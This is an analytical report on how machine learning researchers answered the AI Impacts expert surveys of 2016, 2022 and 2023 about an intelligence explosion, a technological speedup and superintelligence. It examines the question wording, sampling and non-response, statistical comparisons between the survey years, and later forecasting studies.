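# The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI: what researchers said about an intelligence explosion and sudden jumps in capability

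## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the first surveys about it

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and its collaborators ask machine learning researchers what they expect from their field. Respondents to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) read a short argument for an "intelligence explosion". Under this argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

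AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and within thirty years, of AI reaching human level. It asked the same about machines becoming vastly better than people at every profession. The argument for an intelligence explosion is more than sixty years old, and a smaller poll from 2012 and 2013 had used the same two time limits.

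### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, sketched the idea of an intelligence explosion in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine would start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. People usually quote the version in his later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

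Good's argument defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any person is. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the step that makes the argument recursive. If people designed the first such machine, and it can design something better than the best that people can design, then it can design something better than itself. The same holds for the machine it designs, and so on. Good concluded that human intelligence "would be left far behind", and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it.

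Chalmers restated the argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, or deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

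Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises do not guarantee it. They imply a series of machines, each better than the last, but not how large each improvement will be. If the improvements shrink, the series can level off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) identifies the central open problem as how much extra ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

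His pessimistic case shows how the loop can fail to produce an explosion. Suppose that an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). Adding that improvement back to the work gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the next round gives log(*w* + log(*w* + log(*w*))). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are about 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvesting the improvements adds almost nothing. An explosion requires a further premise. Yudkowsky quotes one from a later paper by Chalmers, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that within some class of systems, a given increase in the designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Whether anything like this holds for AI research is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement about Good's argument is over the answer.

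Good's argument also doesn't include a timescale. Chalmers discusses a companion argument, the "speed explosion", that does. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AIs running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite. Chalmers points out that the two explosions are logically independent, since machines could improve in either speed or intelligence alone.

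### Four ideas that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate is verbal. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online post that collects the competing definitions, begins from the complaint that people who argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often turn out to mean something unexpected when someone asks them to be specific. Four ideas in particular need separating:

- An **intelligence explosion** is a feedback loop. AI improves AI research, which yields better AI, and progress becomes very fast as a result.
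- **Takeoff speed** is a matter of duration: how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and impact.
- A **discontinuity** is a break from trend, a sudden jump well above the level that earlier progress would have led one to predict.
- **Superintelligence** is a level of ability far above the human one, however AI gets there.

A self-reinforcing loop can run slowly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he does not mean it as an analogy for AI. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the delay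 might be the time it takes to build a chip factory. If every round of improvement had to wait for a new factory, the takeoff could last decades despite the feedback.

Very fast progress need not involve a break from trend. An ability that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, and someone who had plotted the earlier months could have predicted this by extending the curve. A discontinuity can also happen without a feedback loop, for example if a human researcher finds an algorithm that delivers five years' worth of progress in a week and the field then returns to its old pace.

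Superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion if human engineers improved their machines a little every year for a century and the machines never contributed to their own design. The economy could also grow enormously faster without superintelligence. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson, who modeled a world in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. In Hanson's model, the economy doubles within months, although no mind is smarter than a human one.

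The argument that AI Impacts put to researchers includes both a feedback loop and a claim about how fast it works. Researchers therefore have reason to call the argument unlikely if they expect little or no feedback, or if they accept the feedback loop but expect the tenfold acceleration to take fifteen years.

### The Müller and Bostrom poll

Before 2012, polls of AI researchers were small and mostly about when human-level AI would arrive. The AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1973, and others took place at conferences in 2006, 2009 and 2011. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom added a question about what would come afterwards. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of four groups. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent 549 invitations and received 170 responses,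 a rate of 31%.

To avoid loaded terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then to give the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years.

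| Group | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
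| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The pooled figure of 75% depends heavily on who replied. Participants in the general-intelligence conferences supplied 42% of the responses, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The most cited authors, the group closest to what most readers would understand by "AI experts", gave a median answer of 50%. Individual answers also varied widely, with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for the thirty-year question.

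Non-response may also have skewed the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether such skeptics were missing from the sample, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. The three who did gave forecasts that did not suggest non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three people are too few to settle the question. They describe their aim as gauging perceptions rather than obtaining well-founded predictions.

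They concluded from the low two-year figures that experts "allocate a low probability for a fast takeoff". This is a fair reading if takeoff speed means the time from HLMI to superintelligence. Respondents were not asked how machines would get from one to the other, so someone who expected a feedback loop and someone who expected steady human engineering could have given the same number.

### The 2016 survey and its stricter definition

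The first ESPAI, in May and June 2016, covered a broader and more clearly defined population, which was everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21%. That rate is lower than Müller and Bostrom's, but the sample does not rely on people who had chosen to attend a conference about general intelligence. The organizers did not mention the survey's content in the invitation, and they offered payment. Both choices should have made the responses less skewed toward people with strong views. A comparison with 399 researchers who had not replied found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, but it did not measure interest in the subject.

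Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, to keep the survey to about 12 minutes, so many questions had far fewer than 352 answers. For example, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists between 59 and 71 answers for each question about what drives progress in AI.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists the three questions about an intelligence explosion together, with the argument question last. The speedup question asks for the chance that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The superintelligence question asks for the chance of machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions. Both use Müller and Bostrom's horizons of two and thirty years after HLMI. AI Impacts kept the wording of all three questions in 2022.

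The two surveys' superintelligence questions are not equivalent, even though they use the same time horizons. Müller and Bostrom's question covered "most professions", while the ESPAI's covered all of them. The ESPAI wording also counts machines as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that did every job only slightly better than a person, at a thousandth of the cost, would therefore qualify, though few people would call it superintelligent in Chalmers's sense.

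The ESPAI also changed the starting point, HLMI, which it defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think of feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues call this definition "more demanding" than the one they adapted. According to AI Impacts, the organizers changed it partly because they feared that people had taken the earlier one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

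A stricter definition makes HLMI arrive later, and it also changes the meaning of every question about what happens next, because those questions count time from HLMI's arrival. Suppose machines match typical workers in most professions in 2050, take over AI research in 2051, and make technological progress ten times faster by 2052, but master the last manual trades only in 2056. HLMI then arrives in 2050 by Müller and Bostrom's definition, with the speedup following within two years, but in 2056 by the ESPAI definition, four years after the speedup. A respondent who predicted exactly this sequence might answer the two-year question with a number near 100%, since the speedup will have happened by then, or near zero, since no comparable speedup is still to come.

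The stricter definition should raise the probabilities for superintelligence, because machines that already beat people at every task have less far to go than machines that match a typical worker in most jobs. The instruction to think of feasibility should lower the probabilities for the speedup question, because the period begins when machines could do all research, and companies might still need years to build enough of them and put them to work. The 2016 median for superintelligence within two years was 10%, the same as in the earlier poll, but the two questions had different starting and end points, so the match is weak evidence that the two groups held the same view.

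It is also doubtful that respondents applied the definition literally. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do AI research. Yet the median respondent who gave a date for HLMI gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while a separate random group, asked about particular occupations, gave the job of AI researcher a 50% chance of being automated within 50 years. Some respondents may have pictured HLMI as a machine that could not yet do their own work, in which case the loop in Good's argument would not have started when such a machine arrived.

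## The 2022 answers and how they compare with 2016

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, it kept the definition of HLMI that some respondents in 2016 seem not to have taken literally, so any misreading the definition caused the first time probably recurred. This makes the answers harder to interpret but the two surveys easier to compare. In the blog post announcing the results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace (2022), who led both surveys, writes that the new one was "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", apart from a couple of added questions.

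### Who answered

AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2021 to its own survey and left the other half for another group's survey. It contacted everyone in its half whose email address it could find, about 4,271 people. Between June 12 and August 3, 2022, 738 of them responded, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%, compared with 21% in 2016.

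*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey and that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. The dropouts probably had little effect on the answers about an intelligence explosion, because those questions came in the second of the survey's seven parts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that the 2022 blog post was terse and thinks this may have led people to underestimate how robust the methods were.

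As in 2016, each person received a random subset of the questions. The speedup question received 339 answers, the superintelligence question 371 and the argument question 386, compared with 225, 213 and 232 in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2022 figures. It is an earlier version of the journal article and is mainly about a larger rerun in 2023.

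Therefore, at most about half of the respondents answered any one of the three questions. The three groups overlap, since 1,096 answers came from 738 people, but they are not identical, so differences between the answers to two questions could partly reflect who answered them. For a percentage near 50, samples of this size give a margin of error of about 5 points in 2022 and 6 points in 2016. These margins account for chance but not for the possibility that the 83% who did not respond hold different views.

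AI Impacts assigned questions at random, except to people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019. Those people received the questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could follow the same group's answers over time (a "matched panel").

### What the wording admits

The answers are easy to quote as forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but none of the questions was about exactly that, so small details in their wording matter a great deal.

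The speedup question comes closest. It gives a tenfold increase in the pace of technological improvement only as an example, so a respondent who expected progress to become five times faster could reasonably have counted that. Respondents also had to decide how to measure technological improvement. The speedup has to result from machine intelligence, but it doesn't have to involve a feedback loop. A speedup produced by billions of machine researchers who never improved their own design would count.

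The superintelligence question also counts machines that are only "vastly cheaper" than people. Since HLMI is already better and cheaper than human workers at every task, a fall in its price alone could be enough to meet this condition. In another question, AI Impacts told respondents in 2016 that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. If the cost of running HLMI fell at that rate, it would drop by a factor of less than two in two years, but by a factor of 8,000 in thirty. Anyone who expected this trend to continue and read "or vastly cheaper" literally should have put the thirty-year probability close to 100%. The median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022. Either respondents expected hardware to improve much more slowly, or many of them were thinking about capability and overlooked the clause about cost.

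The argument question is further from a forecast. The argument concerns what would happen if AI systems did nearly all research and development, and it does not mention HLMI. It leaves open whether AI systems ever will do that much, so a researcher who is certain that they never will can still consider the argument correct.

The claim about speed is only that the feedback loop "could" bring a more than tenfold acceleration in under five years, and "could" is seriously ambiguous. A researcher might think that, if AI did nearly all research, there would be a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold speedup within five years. If they read "could" literally, they should choose the highest band, "quite likely", because they believe the speedup is possible. If they read it as "would", they should choose the lowest band, "quite unlikely".

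An answer of "about even chance" could therefore mean either that the respondent took the wording literally and seriously doubts whether a fast explosion is possible at all, or that they read it loosely and think an explosion has about a 50% chance of happening once AI is doing the research. The percentages do not show how many people read it each way, and even the survey's organizers have treated the answers as a forecast. A figure caption in the 2024 version of their paper describes them as the likelihood of a more than tenfold acceleration "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved", although the argument neither mentions HLMI nor predicts that the acceleration will happen.

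### The results

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speedup question** (number of answers) | 225 | 339 |
| Median, within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| Median, within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% |
| **Superintelligence question** (number of answers) | 213* | 371 |
| Median, within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| Median, within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% |
| **Argument question** (number of answers) | 232 | 386 |
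| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

*214 for the thirty-year answer.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For the two-year questions in 2016, Grace and colleagues reported an interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) of 5% to 50% for the speedup and 1% to 25% for superintelligence. So at least a quarter of respondents put the chance of a dramatic speedup within two years of HLMI at 50% or more, while at least another quarter put it at 5% or less. Respondents were just as divided about the argument in 2022, when none of the five bands was chosen by much more than a quarter of them.

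Their 2017 paper on the first survey said researchers saw explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable." This fits the median answers for the first two years, which are the only ones the paper cites in support, but not the thirty-year answers, where the median respondent gave a dramatic speedup an 80% chance. In her 2022 announcement, Grace instead used the thirty-year figures and wrote that the median respondent thinks both the speedup and superintelligence will "probably" happen. The speedup medians were identical in 2016 and 2022, though a reader who saw only these two summaries might conclude that researchers had changed their minds.

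The journal article covers both horizons and the argument question. According to the article, the median participant in the 2022 and 2023 surveys "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence. This is closer to the data than either of the earlier summaries, although it still describes only the median participant, and respondents disagreed widely.

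The median answer to the argument question, "about even chance", was also close to being "unlikely". In 2022, 46% of respondents chose one of the two lower bands. If about 16 of the 386 had chosen one of those instead of a higher one, the median would have been "unlikely". The 2016 result was closer still, with 49% in the lower bands. The 2016 percentages in the 2017 paper (26, 24, 21, 17 and 12, from lowest band to highest) differ slightly from those AI Impacts later published, and put the median exactly on the boundary between "unlikely" and "about even chance".

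In 2022, 54% of respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument even odds or better of being correct, but this majority means little because 67% gave it even odds or worse. Respondents who chose the middle band are counted in both figures.

### Did opinion change?

AI Impacts describes the 2022 answers to the argument question as similar to those from 2016, because the share of respondents answering "about even chance" or higher rose only from 51% to 54%. This report's own calculations, below, use only the percentages and sample sizes that AI Impacts published.

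The three-point rise is well within sampling error. Its standard error is about four points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of five points to a rise of eleven. The average also hardly changed, from about 44% in 2016 to 45% in 2022, if each answer is treated as the midpoint of the chosen probability band.

A chi-squared test can detect a change in the shape of the distribution that neither figure would reveal. In the two surveys combined, 22.6% of the 618 respondents chose "likely". If opinion had been the same in both years, about 52 people should have chosen it in 2016 and 87 in 2022. The actual numbers were about 39 and 100. Squaring the gap for each year and dividing by the expected number gives two results that add up to 5.2. The same calculation for all five bands gives a total of about 11.2. With five bands and two surveys, the test has four degrees of freedom,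 so chance alone would produce a total at least that large about 2% of the time. The slightly different percentages in the 2017 paper give 11.8, also about a 2% result.

The distribution of answers probably changed, even though researchers in 2022 were no more convinced by the argument on average than those in 2016. Most of the change was in the two highest bands, where the share answering "likely" rose from 17% to 26% and "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%. At the other end, "quite unlikely" fell from 25% to 20%. The two extreme bands together shrank from 37% of respondents to 27%, so a smaller share of researchers held a firm view either way.

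This is modest evidence, and it does not show that any individual became less certain. The test treats the two surveys as independent random samples, although a few people took part in both, and a 2% result is weaker evidence when several questions could have shown a difference. The population had also changed. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and 4,271 in 2022, even though the 2022 group came from only half of the authors at the same two conferences. By that measure the field had grown about fivefold, and many of the newcomers must have entered it after the first survey. If they were more cautious than their seniors, the distribution would have narrowed without anybody changing their mind. The matched panel is better suited to separating these explanations because it compares the same people's answers over time.

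The rise in the thirty-year median for superintelligence, from 50% to 60%, is harder to assess. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so a median can jump by ten points when only a few answers change. The median's margin of error runs from about the 43rd to the 57th percentile of answers in 2016, and from the 45th to the 55th in 2022. If many people answered 50% or 60% in both years, those ranges overlap and chance could explain the rise. Even if the rise is real, respondents may have given higher answers because they expected computing to get cheaper or because they expected smarter machines.

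### From two years to thirty

The speedup medians of 20% and 80% look like two points on a single forecast. A second calculation, also not from AI Impacts, shows what kind of forecast that would have to be.

If the chance of a dramatic speedup were the same in every year after HLMI until one occurred, a 20% chance within two years would imply about a 96% chance within thirty (1 − 0.8^15). The median answer for thirty years was 80%, which implies that the yearly chance falls from about 10.6% in the first two years to an average of about 4.8% after that. The superintelligence medians follow the same pattern. A constant yearly chance that gives 10% within two years would give 79% within thirty, well above the median answers of 50% and 60%.

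A falling yearly chance could reflect a belief that, if machines take over all research at once, the largest gains might come early, while easy improvements are still available. If those early gains did not make progress dramatically faster, gains in later years would be less likely to do so.

It could also reflect uncertainty about whether such a speedup is possible. A respondent who is 81% sure that it is, and who thinks that if so it has a constant 13% chance of happening each year, would answer 20% and 80%, matching the medians. Their overall estimate of the yearly chance would still fall over time, because each year without a speedup is further evidence that none is coming. Almost all of the 20% missing from the thirty-year answer would then reflect doubt that the speedup can happen at all, rather than an expectation that it will take longer than thirty years.

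Another possible explanation is that some respondents misread the question. The two medians add up to 100%, as one would expect if respondents treated "within two years" and "within thirty years" as separate alternatives and divided 100% between them. Someone who answered 20% and 80% in this way would have been certain of a speedup within thirty years. Grace and colleagues found this mistake in the 2022 questions about when AI would reach various milestones. They discarded answers from 16 respondents whose probabilities added up to 100% and who had elsewhere given probabilities that fell as the period grew longer, which is logically inconsistent. The sum may still be a coincidence for the speedup question, because the superintelligence medians add up to only 60% and 70%.

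All three explanations depend on someone having held the forecast in question, but possibly no one did. AI Impacts calculated the medians of the two-year and thirty-year answers separately, so they may come from different people. Suppose three people responded. Ana answers 20% for two years and 96% for thirty, Ben answers 5% and 80%, and Chen answers 60% and 70%. The medians are 20% and 80%, although nobody gave that pair of answers. The medians also imply that the yearly chance falls over time, but only Chen's answers imply this. Ana's yearly chance is constant, and Ben's rises, because a constant chance that gave 5% after two years would reach only 54% after thirty.

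Real respondents could be just as varied, since the middle half of the two-year answers in 2016 ranged from 5% to 50%. How researchers expect the chance of a speedup to change over time would have to be calculated from each person's pair of answers. AI Impacts released anonymized data that makes this possible.

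## Later surveys and the reliability of the answers

AI Impacts ran the survey a third time in October 2023. Over the previous year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out and governments had begun to discuss regulating AI. Respondents expected HLMI much sooner than in 2022, but the medians for the intelligence explosion questions had not changed.

### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. They wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Although the survey was almost four times as large as the previous one, it collected fewer answers about an explosion, because only about a tenth of respondents received each of these questions. The speedup medians were again 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty (298 and 297 answers). The superintelligence medians were again 10% and 60% (281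 and 282). The median answer to the argument question was still "about even chance" (299), and a majority still gave the argument even odds or better. Many readers will have seen this last result presented as a forecast, because the paper's figure caption is misleading.

Grace and colleagues combined all the individual forecasts and estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The wider choice of venues probably doesn't explain the shift, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample wherever the team checked.

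The speedup and superintelligence questions assume HLMI exists, so respondents could consistently expect it thirteen years sooner without changing their other answers. Someone who thinks machines would need more than two years to transform technology may think so whether HLMI arrives in 2047 or 2060. If most respondents reasoned this way, the stable medians reflect a settled view.

Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to be able to do their own job much sooner than respondents in 2022 had. Grace and colleagues compared the two years using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The date for a 50% chance of automating the job of "AI researcher" moved about 22 years earlier, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved about 12 years earlier. Whatever made AI research look easier to automate might also have changed respondents' views of what automated research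 could achieve, but the medians show no such change.

However, a median can stay the same even when opinions change. In 2022, 46% of respondents put the argument in one of the two "unlikely" bands and 21% chose the middle one. If the middle band stayed that size, the share answering "unlikely" could have fallen to 30% without changing the median. The medians for the other two questions are round numbers that many people probably chose, so they could also have stayed the same despite a shift in opinion.

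Many respondents may also have had no view to change. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, and the survey took about 16 minutes. Someone seeing the speedup question for the first time may feel that a speedup is unlikely at once but likely eventually, and could naturally express that as 20% and 80% in any survey year. This seems at least as plausible as a settled view. A first check would be whether respondents in the anonymized data who expect HLMI early also expect more to follow from it.

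Results from the fourth survey, in 2024, would help, but they do not seem to have been published. In October 2025 AI Impacts described them as "coming soon" in its FAQ on the survey's methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written in early 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The newest available answers about an explosion are three years old. Since then AI has taken over part of the work that the explosion argument is about, AI research and development. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

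### Tasks, occupations and the respondents' own job

The most serious evidence against the reliability of the answers comes from a question that AI Impacts asked in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and others for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates are at least 69 years apart in every survey, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks.

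| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it, but they mention several differences that might matter. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, including one in which respondents had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some people may also have pictured companies actually replacing their workers, although both definitions included an instruction to think of feasibility rather than adoption.

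A second framing effect came from the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the number of years until its probability reached certain levels. In 2023, respondents using the first format put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those using the second.

In the FAQ, Grace lists inconsistency first among the survey's serious limitations. She replies that such sensitivity is not unusual, and that the team asks about the same topic in several ways to expose it and reduce its influence. This is a fair answer for the date of HLMI, because readers can see both results and the published figure weights them equally. It does not apply to the explosion questions, because each has only one wording. The paper calls the speedup and superintelligence questions "two framings" of one question, but they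 concern different events, so the difference between their medians does not measure a framing effect.

AI Impacts also asked about the speedup and superintelligence in the format that produces later dates, giving respondents fixed periods of two and thirty years and asking for probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested whether the format has the same effect when the periods begin with HLMI. If it does, respondents would have predicted a faster speedup had AI Impacts asked how many years it would take.

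Grace and colleagues cite another study that found a much larger effect, but this effect is probably less relevant. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Grace replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that people who mean one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is even stronger for the explosion questions, where the medians range from 10% to 80%.

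Some respondents may picture HLMI as still needing human AI researchers, a problem that more question wordings would not solve. The combined forecasts from 2016 put the automation of the AI researcher's job roughly forty years after HLMI, although HLMI by definition includes that job. The gap between the medians was much smaller. In 2023, "computer and mathematical" work was the most common category among the occupations respondents named as likely to be among the last automated. Anyone who pictures HLMI this way has good reason to give a low probability to a speedup within two years of it, but might give a much higher one for the two years after machines take over AI research.

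The published medians for the speedup and superintelligence questions may therefore underestimate what researchers expect from HLMI as AI Impacts defined it. The size of the error depends on how many people misread the term, which is unknown. The argument question doesn't have this problem because it does not mention HLMI.

### Non-response and forecasting skill

A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias. Grace writes in the FAQ that this is normal for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. Another large survey of AI researchers, from 2025, had a 4% response rate. As in 2016, the invitation was vague about the content, and the organizers paid respondents, this time $50.

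A normal response rate can still give a biased sample, so the team also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People in industry were 61% as likely to take part as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. These differences would matter if the groups held different views. The team found few links between such characteristics and respondents' views on when HLMI would arrive or how good its effects would be, but it did not report the same check for the intelligence explosion questions.

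Much of Grace's defense concerns another result, the median estimate of at least 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe. She shows that the median is still 5% among people who had given the social effects of advanced AI little or no thought, so enthusiasts cannot be producing it. The argument is convincing for that result. However, it relies on most respondents not having thought much about the subject, which makes the sample less biased but also less expert. The answers about an intelligence explosion may well represent what machine learning researchers think, though many of them were giving a first impression.

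These researchers are also not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. They give two reasons the answers are still useful. An average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are not, and policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, so informed guesses are better than none. Grace adds in the FAQ that the numbers are rough estimates and a reason for more careful analysis. The first reason holds only if people's errors point in different directions, because averaging does not remove an error that most of them share.

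### How the dated forecasts have fared

Nobody can check the answers about an intelligence explosion yet, but the same surveys contain forecasts with dates. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was to solve one from a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by 2050, a later date than for any other task.

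In October 2026, three years after the survey, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, also produced with AI. Whether either proof meets the survey's wording depends on how much people guided the work after setting the problem. But the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to, and that condition is easier to meet than actually producing a proof without human help. It is now hard to argue that the task is decades away.

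The early result fits a pattern, although one such result does not refute a forecast that spread its probability over many decades. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one, a looser version of the mathematics question (*Wave 2*, 2025). According to Bazir's summary of the results, the experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a little over a year after the survey.

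In the panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of the post pointed out that this score means only five problems out of fifteen, so two or three more correct answers account for much of the gap between the 2026 forecast and GPT-5.2's score. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

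These errors are all in the same direction, so averaging the answers cannot remove them. But they are errors about how soon AI will acquire an ability, while the explosion questions are about what happens after it does. A researcher can be wrong by decades about the timing and still be right about what follows. The errors are therefore a reason to distrust the HLMI dates, but only a weak reason to think the explosion probabilities are too low.

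### Smaller studies since 2023

Wave 4 of LEAP covered AI research and development, and the institute designed it to collect forecasts about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Most of the published questions address that mechanism indirectly. The median expert expected the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and the capacity of the largest data centers to reach 92 gigawatts, 2.6 times its 2024 level. Neither forecast is evidence that the typical expert expected an explosion before 2030, although investors and data center builders could be slow to react to one.

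In a pilot study from August 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters directly about acceleration. The researchers defined faster progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms, so that someone could later check whether it had happened. A new model's gain in effective compute over an older model is how many times more computing power the older one would have needed to match it without the newer algorithms. Participants gave the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

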